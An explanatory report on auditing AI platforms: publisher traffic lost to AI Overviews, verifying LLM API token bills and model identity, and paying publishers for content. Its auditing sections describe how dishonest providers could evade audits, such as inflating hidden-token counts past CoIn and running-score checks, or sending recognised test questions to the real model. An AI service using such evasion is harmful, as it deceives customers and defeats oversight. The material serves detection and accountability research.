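Outsiders can now show that AI Overviews reduced total visits to websites by American desktop users in early 2026, but they can't show this for a particular publisher. Participants in the two main groups made roughly 40,000 organic clicks in total. A site that received one in a thousand of those would have had 40, about 20 in each group. It would need around 700 across both groups to reliably detect a 20% drop, which would take nearly twenty times as many participants. A large newspaper might be able to afford a panel of that size, but a gardening site could not.

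Google could run the same test for any site of reasonable size, on phones as well as computers. Agarwal assumes Google has already run such tests on millions of users. Google could also measure the effect on its advertising income, whereas the extension could only count clicks on advertisements.

To measure how opting out of AI summaries would affect the gardening site's clicks, Google would have to keep showing the summaries but omit the site from them in a random share of searches. The difference in clicks between those searches and the rest would estimate what the site would gain or lose by opting out, which a publisher needs to know before deciding. Google's current click reports can't provide this estimate because they count only the visits that happened.

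## Checking what a model provider delivers and bills

Unlike publishers, who cannot run Google's experiments, a software firm that buys access to an AI model can run its own, such as sending the same question a hundred times and comparing the answers. But much of the firm's bill depends on what happens inside the provider's computers, which it cannot see.

Providers charge by the token, a short chunk of text. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider usually hides most or all of it but still charges for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens", and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 of them. Providers have some good reasons for hiding the reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on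 it and it may contain private information.

Suppose the firm whose tool reads contracts for lawyers gets back 1,000 tokens of analysis, and the provider reports another 9,000 hidden ones. At $10 per million tokens, the output costs 10 cents, and the firm must rely on the provider's count for 9 of them. If the provider overcounts the hidden tokens by 20%, it adds 1,800 tokens, or 1.8 cents. Over a million contracts, that is $18,000 on top of a correct bill of $100,000. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of AI agents that overspent, puts the usual range at 5 to 50 hidden tokens for every visible one, so the ratio of 9 in this example is not extreme.

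A reply contains no proof of which model wrote it, so a provider could also save money by substituting a cheaper model or by quantising the one the customer requested, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Quantising may make the answers slightly worse.

### Counting the tokens

Even visible tokens are hard to count, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge the customer double for the same word.

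Customers could challenge unlikely splits if the provider had to publish the probability the model gave each token. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest believable split is then NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. But a simple shortcut let a simulated provider overcharge by up to 11.2% on one small model. The shortcut worked at settings that make a model's wording more random, which suit creative writing better than contracts. Charging by the character would remove the incentive, since "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it. It would not help with hidden reasoning, because the customer can't count hidden characters.

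*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit for visible text. The auditor sends a prompt, estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write the reply, and subtracts that estimate from the number the provider reports. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each reply, multiplies it by 1 plus a small weight times the difference. An honest provider's score stays at 1 on average. The auditor flags any provider whose score passes 20, which keeps the chance of a false accusation at 5% or less, however long the audit lasts.

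With a weight of 0.07 and two extra tokens in every reply, the score would grow by 14% with each reply and pass 20 after 23 replies if there were no noise. In simulations, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 replies, and none of the 150 audits of each honest provider raised a false alarm. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities, which the owner of a closed model would have to supply, and nobody has yet tried the audit on a commercial provider.

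*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the provider commit to its count of hidden reasoning tokens without revealing the text. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint, combines the fingerprints into one short code, and sends the code to an auditor. The auditor requests a few fingerprints at random and checks that they are consistent with the code. Because a provider could still pad the reasoning with junk before computing the code, small neural networks also check whether the sampled pieces fit together and relate to the answer.

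CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cheating when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. It would therefore be weak against the 20% overcount in the contract example. Its networks also wrongly rejected between 12% and 17% of genuine samples when tested separately, so an honest provider might have to reveal its reasoning to show that it hadn't padded the count.

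A determined provider could do much better than this. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on CoIn, on the running-score audit, and on a method that predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and answer. Undetected, the attacks inflated the count by an average of 1,469% under CoIn and by 50.85% under the running-score audit, where the customer can read all the reasoning. In each case the provider supplied the evidence and could run the audit itself before submitting that evidence. Changing part of CoIn's test after the provider had committed to its count cut the pass rate of fabricated reasoning from 73% to at most 28%. That would make cheating riskier, but a count that passed could still be false.

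### Identifying the model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced an early method for checking which model a service runs. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, such as a Llama model whose weights (the numbers that define it) Meta has published. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to both the copy and the service, ten times each, and counts how often two replies to the same prompt match at the same position. If replies from the same source match each other much more often than they match replies from the other source, the two models probably differ. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets of replies together and remeasures the gap.

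A test's power is its probability of catching a real difference. With false alarms limited to 5%, this one had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantised or otherwise altered. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, and found that 11 did not match Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any cost-saving change that could affect the answers. (Percy Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team shared no results with any provider before publication.)

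A mismatch does not prove that a company cheated, since a software bug could also cause it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran models on their own machines with the randomness switched off, and the replies never exactly matched those from commercial services running the same models. They also showed that the test of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from a quantised model. A provider could also escape detection by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model.

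Later tests are more sensitive, but they have gaps. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, and could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, returned those probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reliably caught providers adding hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour, but missed mildly quantised versions of two models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a service sends to a different model.

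Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude. They can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service, or the official service's answers with its own past ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a low-cost way to make the second comparison. Neither comparison would expose a provider that had served a cheaper model than advertised from the first day.

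### What auditors have found on real services

The clearest discrepancies involve intermediaries. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested three resellers in depth, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its replies to specially chosen questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they draw no conclusions about the resellers' intentions.

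In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. They found undisclosed model substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that did not match the published prices. Customers can run the same billing check by multiplying the token counts by the published prices and comparing the result with the invoice.

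Customers can check whether their bills include caching discounts. Providers often store text they have recently processed and charge less when a customer sends it again. If 18,000 of a request's 20,000 tokens are cached, and the price per million tokens is $2 for new text and 20 cents for cached text, the input should cost 0.76 cents. A gateway that ignored the discount would charge 4 cents.

Model makers have also delivered less than customers expected. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests for about a month from 5 August 2025, and another bug affected some requests in late August and early September. Anthropic said it never intentionally lowers quality. InfoQ (2025) reported three bugs in all, none caused by heavy demand.

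A provider may not know that its service has got worse. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep its replies short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but InfoQ (2026) reported that broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

None of these studies found a model's maker overcounting hidden tokens. The overcharging figures, from 11.2% to 1,469%, come from experiments in which researchers acted as a dishonest provider. They are good evidence that a provider could overcharge without being noticed, but not that any provider has done so.

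### Whether competition keeps providers honest

A provider that overcharges risks losing customers, many of whom can switch to another provider. Anyone can host an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) tested 18 hosts and found that an average of 12.2 offered each model through an OpenAI-compatible interface. Switching hosts may require little more than a new address and access key.

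Customers can also compare providers without relying on the token count. The contract firm could run the same thousand contracts through two providers and compare the total bills and the quality of the analyses. An overcount would show up as a higher price per contract, which the firm could weigh like any other price. This is the best argument for leaving token counting to the market.

Many customers compare prices per token, and Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that this can make competition encourage cheating. If an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, a dishonest one can advertise $8, report 25% more tokens than it used and earn the same from each answer. It looks 20% cheaper and wins customers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that more expensive hosts of the same open-weight model were consistently faster, but that price did not indicate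 the quality of the answers.

Switching providers also costs money, though some of these costs are smaller than they look. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of continuing a long conversation with one provider to the cost of moving it to another. Moving it cost about 13 times as much for 10,000 tokens of history and 26 times as much for 200,000, because the old provider had the text in its cache. Without the cache, the new provider was more than 40% cheaper. The extra cost is therefore a one-off charge for each conversation, and a firm that starts a new conversation for every contract would hardly notice it.

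Retesting a product probably costs more. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account by a company with over a dozen AI products, describes having to replace models roughly every 12 months because providers retire them. Each time, the company has to choose a new model, then adapt its prompts and check the results for every affected product. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites evidence that prompts moved to another model lose much of their accuracy unless developers rework them. These forced moves also make it easier to switch providers, since a firm that has to retest everything anyway can consider a rival with little extra work.

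OpenRouter data suggests that customers respond weakly to price. *State of AI* (2026) found that a model 10% cheaper than another had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. If customers responded the same way when one provider raised its prices, the provider in the contract example would lose about 1% of its usage by overcharging 18%. That is a big assumption, because the figure comes from comparing different models, and customers may simply prefer the expensive ones. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), OpenRouter's customers are also the most interested in being able to switch, while large companies with tested products move more slowly.

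Competition is therefore most likely to protect customers who measure the cost of each finished job and can use several models. A firm tied to one closed model gets less protection, because it can't tell whether a rising bill comes from harder contracts, longer reasoning or a false token count.

### What a provider would have to disclose

The most basic disclosure is a signed usage receipt for every request. It would list the model version, the prices and the number of new input, cached input, hidden reasoning and visible output tokens. The provider's digital signature would stop either side from changing the figures later. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recomputes bills from such receipts and can detect when a bill has counted one request twice and left out another. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request and processed tokens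 at 94.4% to 107.4% of the normal rate, so slower service is a poor reason for providers to refuse to issue receipts.

A receipt shows what the provider counted, but it doesn't prove that the count was right. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) states this limit for gateways. Its receipts prove that the charge follows from the reported usage, but they don't verify the provider's own measurement of that usage. A signed false figure would still be useful evidence in a dispute.

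Checking the count of hidden reasoning tokens is harder. A provider could run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can prove which software and model it ran. Cai and colleagues found that, on a small model, this cut throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. Hoque and colleagues warn that using the sealed area only to count tokens is not enough for hidden reasoning, because a provider could send it filler tokens, so the model itself has to run there. Alternatively, *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking a sample of requests with mathematical proofs that would not expose the model.

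| What the customer wants to check | What the provider would disclose | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the invoice adds up | A signed receipt for each request, with token counts and prices | The counts themselves |
| Whether the model produced the hidden tokens | Proof from trusted hardware, or mathematical proofs for a random sample of requests | The chip maker, or the requests outside the sample |
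| Which model answered | A version number on each receipt, and a public log of each version's precision and standing instructions | The accuracy of the log, which repeated tests can partly check |
| Whether the service has changed | Advance notice of planned changes, and dated reports of faults | The provider's ability to notice its own faults |

None of this would show whether the contract firm's 9,000 tokens of reasoning were necessary. A model that reasons for too long wastes tokens, but the provider has not miscounted them. The firm can limit the reasoning through settings that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, and compare the cost per contract with a rival provider's.

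Receipts and version logs give competitors little to copy, since they contain no reasoning text or weights. Requiring advance notice in every case is harder, because a provider that discovers a new way to make its model produce dangerous material has to fix the problem at once, and announcing the fix beforehand would help attackers. A rule could let providers make urgent changes immediately and log them soon afterwards. Planned changes and retirements don't carry this security risk, and customers need enough notice of them to retest their products, especially when the provider sells a competing tool and can prepare that tool in advance.

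## Paying for content by use when only the platform can measure the use

A contract can sometimes get around missing information by making the total payment depend on how much the platform uses the content. In an earlier example, heavy use of the gardening guides was worth £100,000 a year to the platform and cost the publisher £60,000, while light use was worth £20,000 and cost £10,000, so no fixed price suited both cases. Suppose a heavy user draws on the guides in 800,000 AI answers a year and a light user in 150,000. At 10p an answer, the heavy user pays £80,000 and the light user £15,000. Both the platform and the publisher gain in either case, and the publisher doesn't need to know beforehand which kind of user it has.

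The publisher needs to know afterwards how many answers there were, and only the platform can count them. A heavy user could underreport its count as 600,000 and pay 60, just enough to cover the publisher's cost, and the publisher couldn't tell.

### Four ways of paying

The simplest contract is a flat fee for a set period. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that direct deals with AI companies are worth up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the largest media groups. The publisher can check whether it has been paid, but it has to guess what its content is worth before signing.

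Under payment per crawl, the publisher charges each time an AI company's crawler fetches a page. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, and Amazon's cloud business both run marketplaces for such payments. Both sides can count crawls, but crawl counts are a poor measure of use because one stored copy of a page can serve thousands of answers. If a site's 2,000 pages were each crawled once a week at $0.001 a page, the lowest price in the Prebid guide, the site would earn $104 a year no matter how many answers used those pages.

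Payment per crawl also misses anyone who takes the pages without paying. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) describes data brokers that scrape websites and resell the contents to AI companies and other businesses. It cites an estimate that this trade is worth about $1 billion a year, very little of which reaches publishers. If an AI company bought an article from a broker, the purchase would not appear in the publisher's crawl records.

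Payment per use is based on how often the platform's answers use a publisher's content, while a revenue share gives the publisher part of what the platform earns. Both come closer to what the content is worth, but they depend on records that the publisher doesn't have.

| Payment | Who can count | What the publisher has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Both sides | That the platform keeps to the uses it paid for |
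| Per crawl | Both sides | That crawlers identify themselves, and that nobody obtains the pages another way |
| Per use | The platform | The count, and the platform's idea of what counts as a use |
| Revenue share | The platform | The revenue that goes into the pool, and the figures for every other publisher sharing it |

A publisher in a revenue pool can lose money even if the platform correctly counts the use of that publisher's content, because crediting another publisher with too much use shrinks everyone else's share.

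### What the current schemes tell publishers

Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026 with partners including the Associated Press and Condé Nast. Publishers set their own licensing terms, and AI companies choose content to use as grounding. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) promises payment on "delivered value" and reports on usage, but it doesn't define delivered value or mention a right to audit the reports. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, is one of the buyers, so Microsoft measures some of the use that it has to pay for. In April, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026), Microsoft was talking to other AI companies about joining, and Tim Frank, one of its vice presidents, said the company had no conflicting interests in running such a platform.

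Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a revenue share in August 2025. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reported that publishers would receive 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, starting with a pool of $42.5 million. Digiday described the pool as 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus and from Perplexity's more expensive plans, Pro and Max. The difference matters because Pro and Max subscribers get Comet Plus free. To check its payment, a publisher would need to know how much of each Pro or Max subscription went into the pool. It would also need Perplexity's figures for how often AI answers cited each publisher, since the pool is divided partly by citations.

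ProRata, a start-up that credits and pays content owners, analyses a finished AI answer and splits the credit among sources that match it. Someone with the answer and the articles could make a similar comparison without access to the model. But a match doesn't prove that the model used the article, since another source may contain the same fact.

Google has been testing the AI contribution pilot, which pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Publishers can see a monthly total and some past figures in Search Console, but not how the total is calculated, and payments rise and fall without explanation. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, one early participant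 earns more than $1 million a year, a later one has received $50,000 to $60,000 so far, and several small sites have received less than $1,000 over several months.

One rule in Google's help pages is that content earns money only if it shapes the answer while the model is writing it. A page that only confirms a fact, or that Google links to afterwards, earns nothing. A publisher can therefore see many impressions in AI answers in Search Console for a month in which it earned almost nothing, and it can't tell whether that amount is correct.

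Google objected to the CMA's draft rule on the grounds that a source's "significant contribution" was inherently difficult to determine, but in the pilot it now pays publishers by much the same test. It may be using rough estimates that are good enough for small voluntary payments but that it wouldn't want to defend to a regulator. Even so, it can no longer tell the publishers it pays that no estimate of their contribution exists.

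None of the terms described here lets a publisher audit the platform's count. Individual contracts may include that right, particularly those of the largest publishers, but these contracts are usually confidential.

### Royalties based on an imperfect score

A contribution score estimates how much one supplier's content contributed to a model's output. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out how far payment should depend on such a score when it contains errors. Their example is a platform that trains a model on musicians' catalogues and sells the music the model generates. Use is harder to measure here than in grounding, because the model doesn't fetch a song when it writes a new one, so there is no log of which catalogue it drew on.

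The central quantity is *informativeness*, the slope from a regression of true contribution on measured contribution (the score). If informativeness is 0.4 and one month's score is 10 points higher than another's, the true contribution was on average 4 points higher. Informativeness equals the covariance of the score and the true contribution divided by the variance of the score. When the errors are random and unrelated to the true contribution, it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.4 if the variance of the errors is 1.5 times the variance of the true contributions, and 0.1 if it is 9 times.

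Creators also differ in risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike variable pay. The benchmark royalty rate is informativeness divided by risk aversion, held between 0 and 1. At a risk aversion of 2, a creator with an informativeness of 0.4 would get a 20% royalty, and one with 0.1 would get 5%. If the score credited each catalogue with $50,000 of revenue, the royalties would be $10,000 and $2,500. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the pay.

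Raising the royalty rate makes the creator's pay follow their true contribution more closely, and this benefit grows in proportion to the rate. It also makes their pay vary more with the score, and the loss from this variation grows with the square of the rate. The benchmark is the rate at which the loss from a small further increase would equal the benefit.

A platform that only maximises profit would choose a royalty rate of zero. Suppose a creator with a risk aversion of 2 could earn 10 elsewhere (in thousands of dollars), and the revenue credited to her catalogue has a standard deviation of 5. A 20% royalty gives her pay a standard deviation of 1, and by the model's formula she needs an extra 1 to accept that risk. The platform would therefore have to pay her 11 on average to keep her, when a flat fee of 10 would do. Zero is still the most profitable rate when the score is perfect, because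 her revenue still varies. The benchmark royalty is therefore for an auditor or a policymaker, or for a platform that wants pay to follow contribution for its own sake.

This result assumes that the music already exists. In an extension where creators decide how much effort to put in, a royalty encourages better work, and the rate that creates the most value was about 98% for three example catalogues, compared with at most 38% under the benchmark formula. A platform that wanted new work from its suppliers could therefore profit from paying royalties. A publisher deciding whether to commission next year's gardening guides is closer to this case than one licensing its archive.

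A creator who cannot check the score may misjudge how accurately it reflects her work. If she overestimates its accuracy, she works too hard for her pay, and the platform keeps the benefit. If she underestimates it, she may leave even though the deal was worth having. Zhang and colleagues show that changing the fee or the rate cannot repair this loss, and that the platform has to disclose how informative the score is.

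Creators also have reason to worry that the platform will underreport scores, a possibility the model doesn't cover. A platform that cut every score by a tenth would save $1,000 of the $10,000 royalty, but it would gain nothing from this under a flat fee. So a creator who distrusts the platform may prefer a flat fee even if she doesn't mind risk.

If creators calculated their own scores, they could report steadier scores than the true ones while keeping the average the same. That wouldn't raise their average pay, but it would remove risk that the platform already pays them to bear. No contract that pays a fixed fee plus a percentage of the score can deter this. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the platform to calculate the scores and an auditor, collecting society or regulator to oversee the calculation.

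### How accurate the scores are

To test real scores, Zhang and colleagues needed to know each catalogue's true contribution. They took Stable Audio Open, a public audio-generating model, and trained it further on 475 tracks from 22 artists. Then they trained it 22 more times, leaving out one artist each time. They measured an artist's true contribution to a clip generated by the full model by how much worse the version without that artist was at predicting the clip. They did this for 200 clips and compared the results with estimates from two established methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK, which don't require retraining.

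Both methods ranked the artists poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.05 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores themselves had somewhat higher correlations, of 0.19 and 0.18. At a risk aversion of 2, no artist's score was accurate enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. At a risk aversion of 1 or less, the score for one classical catalogue was accurate enough, but only under D-TRAK.

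The methods also produced scores of very different sizes. The typical EKFAC score was about 8,000 times the true contribution, and the typical D-TRAK score about 5 times. If a contract promised a share of revenue "according to contribution", switching methods could change the payment more than a thousandfold unless someone first adjusted the scores to a common scale. For 6 of the 22 artists, the EKFAC score also tended to fall when their true contribution rose. A contract therefore needs to name the method and how to calibrate it, and to stop the platform from changing either without notice.

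A second test used a different kind of model, two other scoring methods, and written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists. No artist qualified for a royalty in that test either.

These experiments were small, and better methods may come, but the ratio of signal to error would have to improve 25 to 40 times to capture half the benefit of perfect scores. Commercial models train on far more music, so leaving out one artist probably changes them less, which would make contributions even harder to detect. The present flat fees may therefore be sensible for training data, but the case for them is weaker where a platform fetches pages to answer questions and can log each fetch.

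### Paying for facts instead of pages

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying for grounding by a method that publishers could partly check. The team, led from Microsoft Research, uses a language model to split every article into blocks, each a single fact or comment, and indexes which publishers carried each block and when. The model writes its answers from these blocks and cites the ones it used, so the money can be divided by looking up the cited blocks in the index.

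Suppose an answer uses two facts and earns 12p for publishers. Outlet A reported the first fact, outlet B repeated it, and only outlet C reported the second. The team compares three rules for dividing the money.

| Rule | A, first with fact 1 | B, repeated fact 1 | C, only source of fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each fact equally among everyone who carried it | 3p | 3p | 6p |
| Pay whoever published each fact first | 6p | 0p | 6p |
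| Pay for being indispensable to a complete answer | 2p | 2p | 8p |

The last rule pays each outlet in proportion to how often it completes the answer when the outlets are added one at a time in random order. C completes it in every order except the two that start with C, so it gets two thirds of the money.

Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran in June 2026. Publishers with large newsrooms received 42% of the money under an equal split and 46% to 50% when it went to whoever published first. This difference appeared only when the index covered all the articles in the study. An average of 22.4 publishers had carried each cited block, but among the few articles fetched for a single answer, 86% of cited blocks seemed to have only one source, and all three rules divided the money almost identically. An auditor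 with only that answer's log couldn't tell whether a publisher had broken the story or copied it.

The choice of rule matters more to individual publishers than these totals suggest. More than a third of the publishers that carried a cited block would get nothing if only the first to publish it were paid, so they would have little reason to join. Paying only the first also depends on accurate publication times. One specialised site rose from 95th place to 4th under this rule, probably because its recorded times were too early.

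Publishers could catch mistakes like that by looking up their own blocks, the recorded times and the names of everyone else listed. This is an advantage over a contribution score calculated inside a model. But the index doesn't show how many answers cited a block or how much money there was to divide. Publishers would still depend on the platform for both numbers, and the proposal leaves the size of the pool open.

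### When payment replaces sales

Even an accurate payment can have side effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated work trained on it, as the photography site Shutterstock does. The marketplace sets both prices and gives creators a share of their own sales. In one version, it also shares its AI revenue with them, and they can refuse to let it train on their work.

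Suppose a weaker creator needs 10 a month to cover the cost of staying. If the marketplace pays nothing for training data, it has to price human work so that she earns 10 from sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If her share of the AI revenue is 12, the marketplace can raise the price of human work until nobody buys hers, and she will still stay. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, so the payment causes the displacement. Creators earn more overall, but consumers are worse off because more of them switch to AI work, which the marketplace prices at the most they will pay.

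This doesn't carry over directly to news sites, since Google doesn't set their subscription prices. But Google does control how prominently it links to them, and a publisher that relies on AI payments has less reason to leave if its visits fall. The publisher can count its readers, but more of its income would then depend on a monthly figure it can't check. Luo and colleagues don't consider misreporting, but a creator who had lost her customers would be in a poor position to object to it.

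### What an audit clause can fix, and for whom

An audit clause lets the payee, or an expert it appoints, inspect the records behind a payment. It works best for checking counts. If the contract defines a use and requires the platform to keep its logs, an auditor can check that the platform didn't report 800,000 answers as 600,000. An auditor can also check how much subscription revenue went into a pool and whether the platform applied the same formula to everyone. That auditor would need to be independent, because no publisher should see its competitors' figures. The clause should also cover content bought from data brokers, or the platform could avoid the count by buying the same articles from them.

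Contribution scores are harder to audit. An auditor can rerun the platform's formula to find arithmetic errors, but that won't show whether the formula measures contribution. For grounding, the auditor could take a random sample of answers, remove the publisher's page from the sources and have the model answer again. This requires access to the model, and the answer may barely change if another page contains the same fact. For training data, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without the catalogue, which is affordable for 475 tracks but hardly for a large commercial model.

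A publisher also can't learn from an audit what price to ask or what would happen if it left, because the payment records don't contain that information. An accurate count can still produce a very low payment if the price per use is very low.

Because audits are expensive, the clause is mainly useful to publishers that receive large payments. If an audit costs $20,000 and finds that the platform has underpaid by 10% of what it paid over a year, it is worth doing only if those payments came to more than $200,000. The publisher earning $1 million from Google's pilot would recover at least $100,000, but the one that has received $50,000 to $60,000 would recover at most $6,000, and a site with less than $1,000 would recover under $100. Even if all 100 or so publishers in the pilot split one audit equally, each would pay about $200, more than the smallest could recover. Sharing the cost in proportion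 to payments would solve that, but the publishers would have to organise themselves and Google would have to agree.

Small publishers also have little chance of getting the clause, since they join Google's pilot by accepting its standard terms in Search Console. Several larger publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer, and are in a stronger position to ask for an audit.

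## Deciding whether the platform would disclose without a rule

Publishers without bargaining power cannot insist on an audit clause, so they see only what the platform decides to publish. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because two economists argued in 1981 that a well-informed seller will publish nearly everything even if no law requires it. If they are right about AI platforms, a disclosure mandate would add paperwork but little information.

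### Why silence should give a platform away

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both considered a seller who can withhold information but can't lie without being caught.

Suppose Google's AI features send a gardening site 5, 10 or 20 clicks for every 1,000 impressions. Google knows the actual rate, but the site's owner thinks all three are equally likely. Google wants the owner to expect as many clicks as possible, because the owner will then write more guides and ask for less money.

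If Google never published the figure, the site would expect the average of 5, 10 and 20, which is 11.7. Google therefore does better by publishing a 20. A site that hears nothing can then rule out 20, so its estimate drops to 7.5, the average of 5 and 10. Google would now rather publish a 10 than let the site assume 7.5. If Google still publishes nothing, the figure must be 5, so the site knows the figure in every case. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens even if the platform only wants to look better than the site would otherwise assume.

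It does require that the site can check the figure, or has good reason to trust it, and that publishing is cheap. The site must also know that Google has the figure, draw the right conclusion when Google withholds it, and be able to act on that conclusion.

### When silence survives

If nobody can check the figure, Google can say 20 whatever the truth is. The site ignores the claim and goes on expecting 11.7.

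In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when publishing information harms the firm that publishes it. Google's disclosure might show rivals something useful or help people game the rankings. Suppose this harms Google as much as a drop of 6 in the site's estimate. Publishing a 20 is still worthwhile because it leaves Google with 14, more than the 11.7 the site would otherwise assume. Publishing a 10 leaves Google with only 4, less than the lowest figure the site could assume, 5. Google therefore publishes only a 20, and when it publishes nothing, the site estimates 7.5, the average of 5 and 10. If the harm is above 12.5, Google never publishes.

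In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered an audience that isn't sure the seller has any information. Suppose the site thinks there is a three-in-four chance that Google has never measured its clicks. If Google says nothing, it probably has nothing to disclose, and the site's estimate is 10.9. Google can then hide a 5 or a 10, since both are below that estimate. If the site thinks the chance is only one in four, its estimate after silence falls to 8.3, and Google hides only a 5.

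People may also fail to infer that silence means a poor figure. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of this game in a laboratory. Senders published good numbers and withheld poorer ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Publishers rarely find out what an unpublished figure was, so they get little such feedback. In the gardening example, if four sites in five take silence to mean the average, Google does better on the whole by withholding a 10.

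The ability to act matters most for AI search. A publisher can only stay or opt out, so a higher estimate doesn't always change its decision. Suppose a site stays in AI features as long as it expects at least 7 clicks per 1,000 impressions. If Google publishes nothing, the site expects 11.7 and stays, so Google gains nothing by publishing its figure, even if it is 20. If the site needed to expect at least 12, Google would have to publish the 20 to keep it. A platform has the most reason to volunteer figures when its partners would leave without them.

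### Google's record from 2024 to 2026

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and first gave site owners data on clicks from its AI features two and a half years later.

| Date | What Google made public | What a site owner still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI Overviews, with no separate report on them | Any separate figure |
| August 2025 | A statement that total clicks were "relatively stable" over a year | Any number, for the web or for the site |
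| 3 June 2026 | Impressions in AI features, for some sites | Clicks |
| July 2026 | A statement that AI features send "billions" of clicks a week | The site's own share of them |
| 31 August 2026 | The opt-out control, and impressions for many more sites | Clicks |
| 2 November 2026 | Nothing to announce on further data | Clicks |
| 1 December 2026 | Clicks, click-through rates and groups of queries | Visits lost to the summaries |

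Unravelling can't work on a claim like the August 2025 statement. Reid dismissed outside studies showing steep falls as inaccurate but gave no figures of her own. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google hadn't published even a chart, and that a comparison with the previous year was a poor test because AI Overviews had already launched in the United States by then. Tobitt (2025), in *Google told to 'stop the BS'*, reported that search specialists responded with declines recorded in Google's own Search Console. Both sides could be right, since Reid also said that traffic was moving from some sites to others, and a site can lose traffic while the total stays stable.

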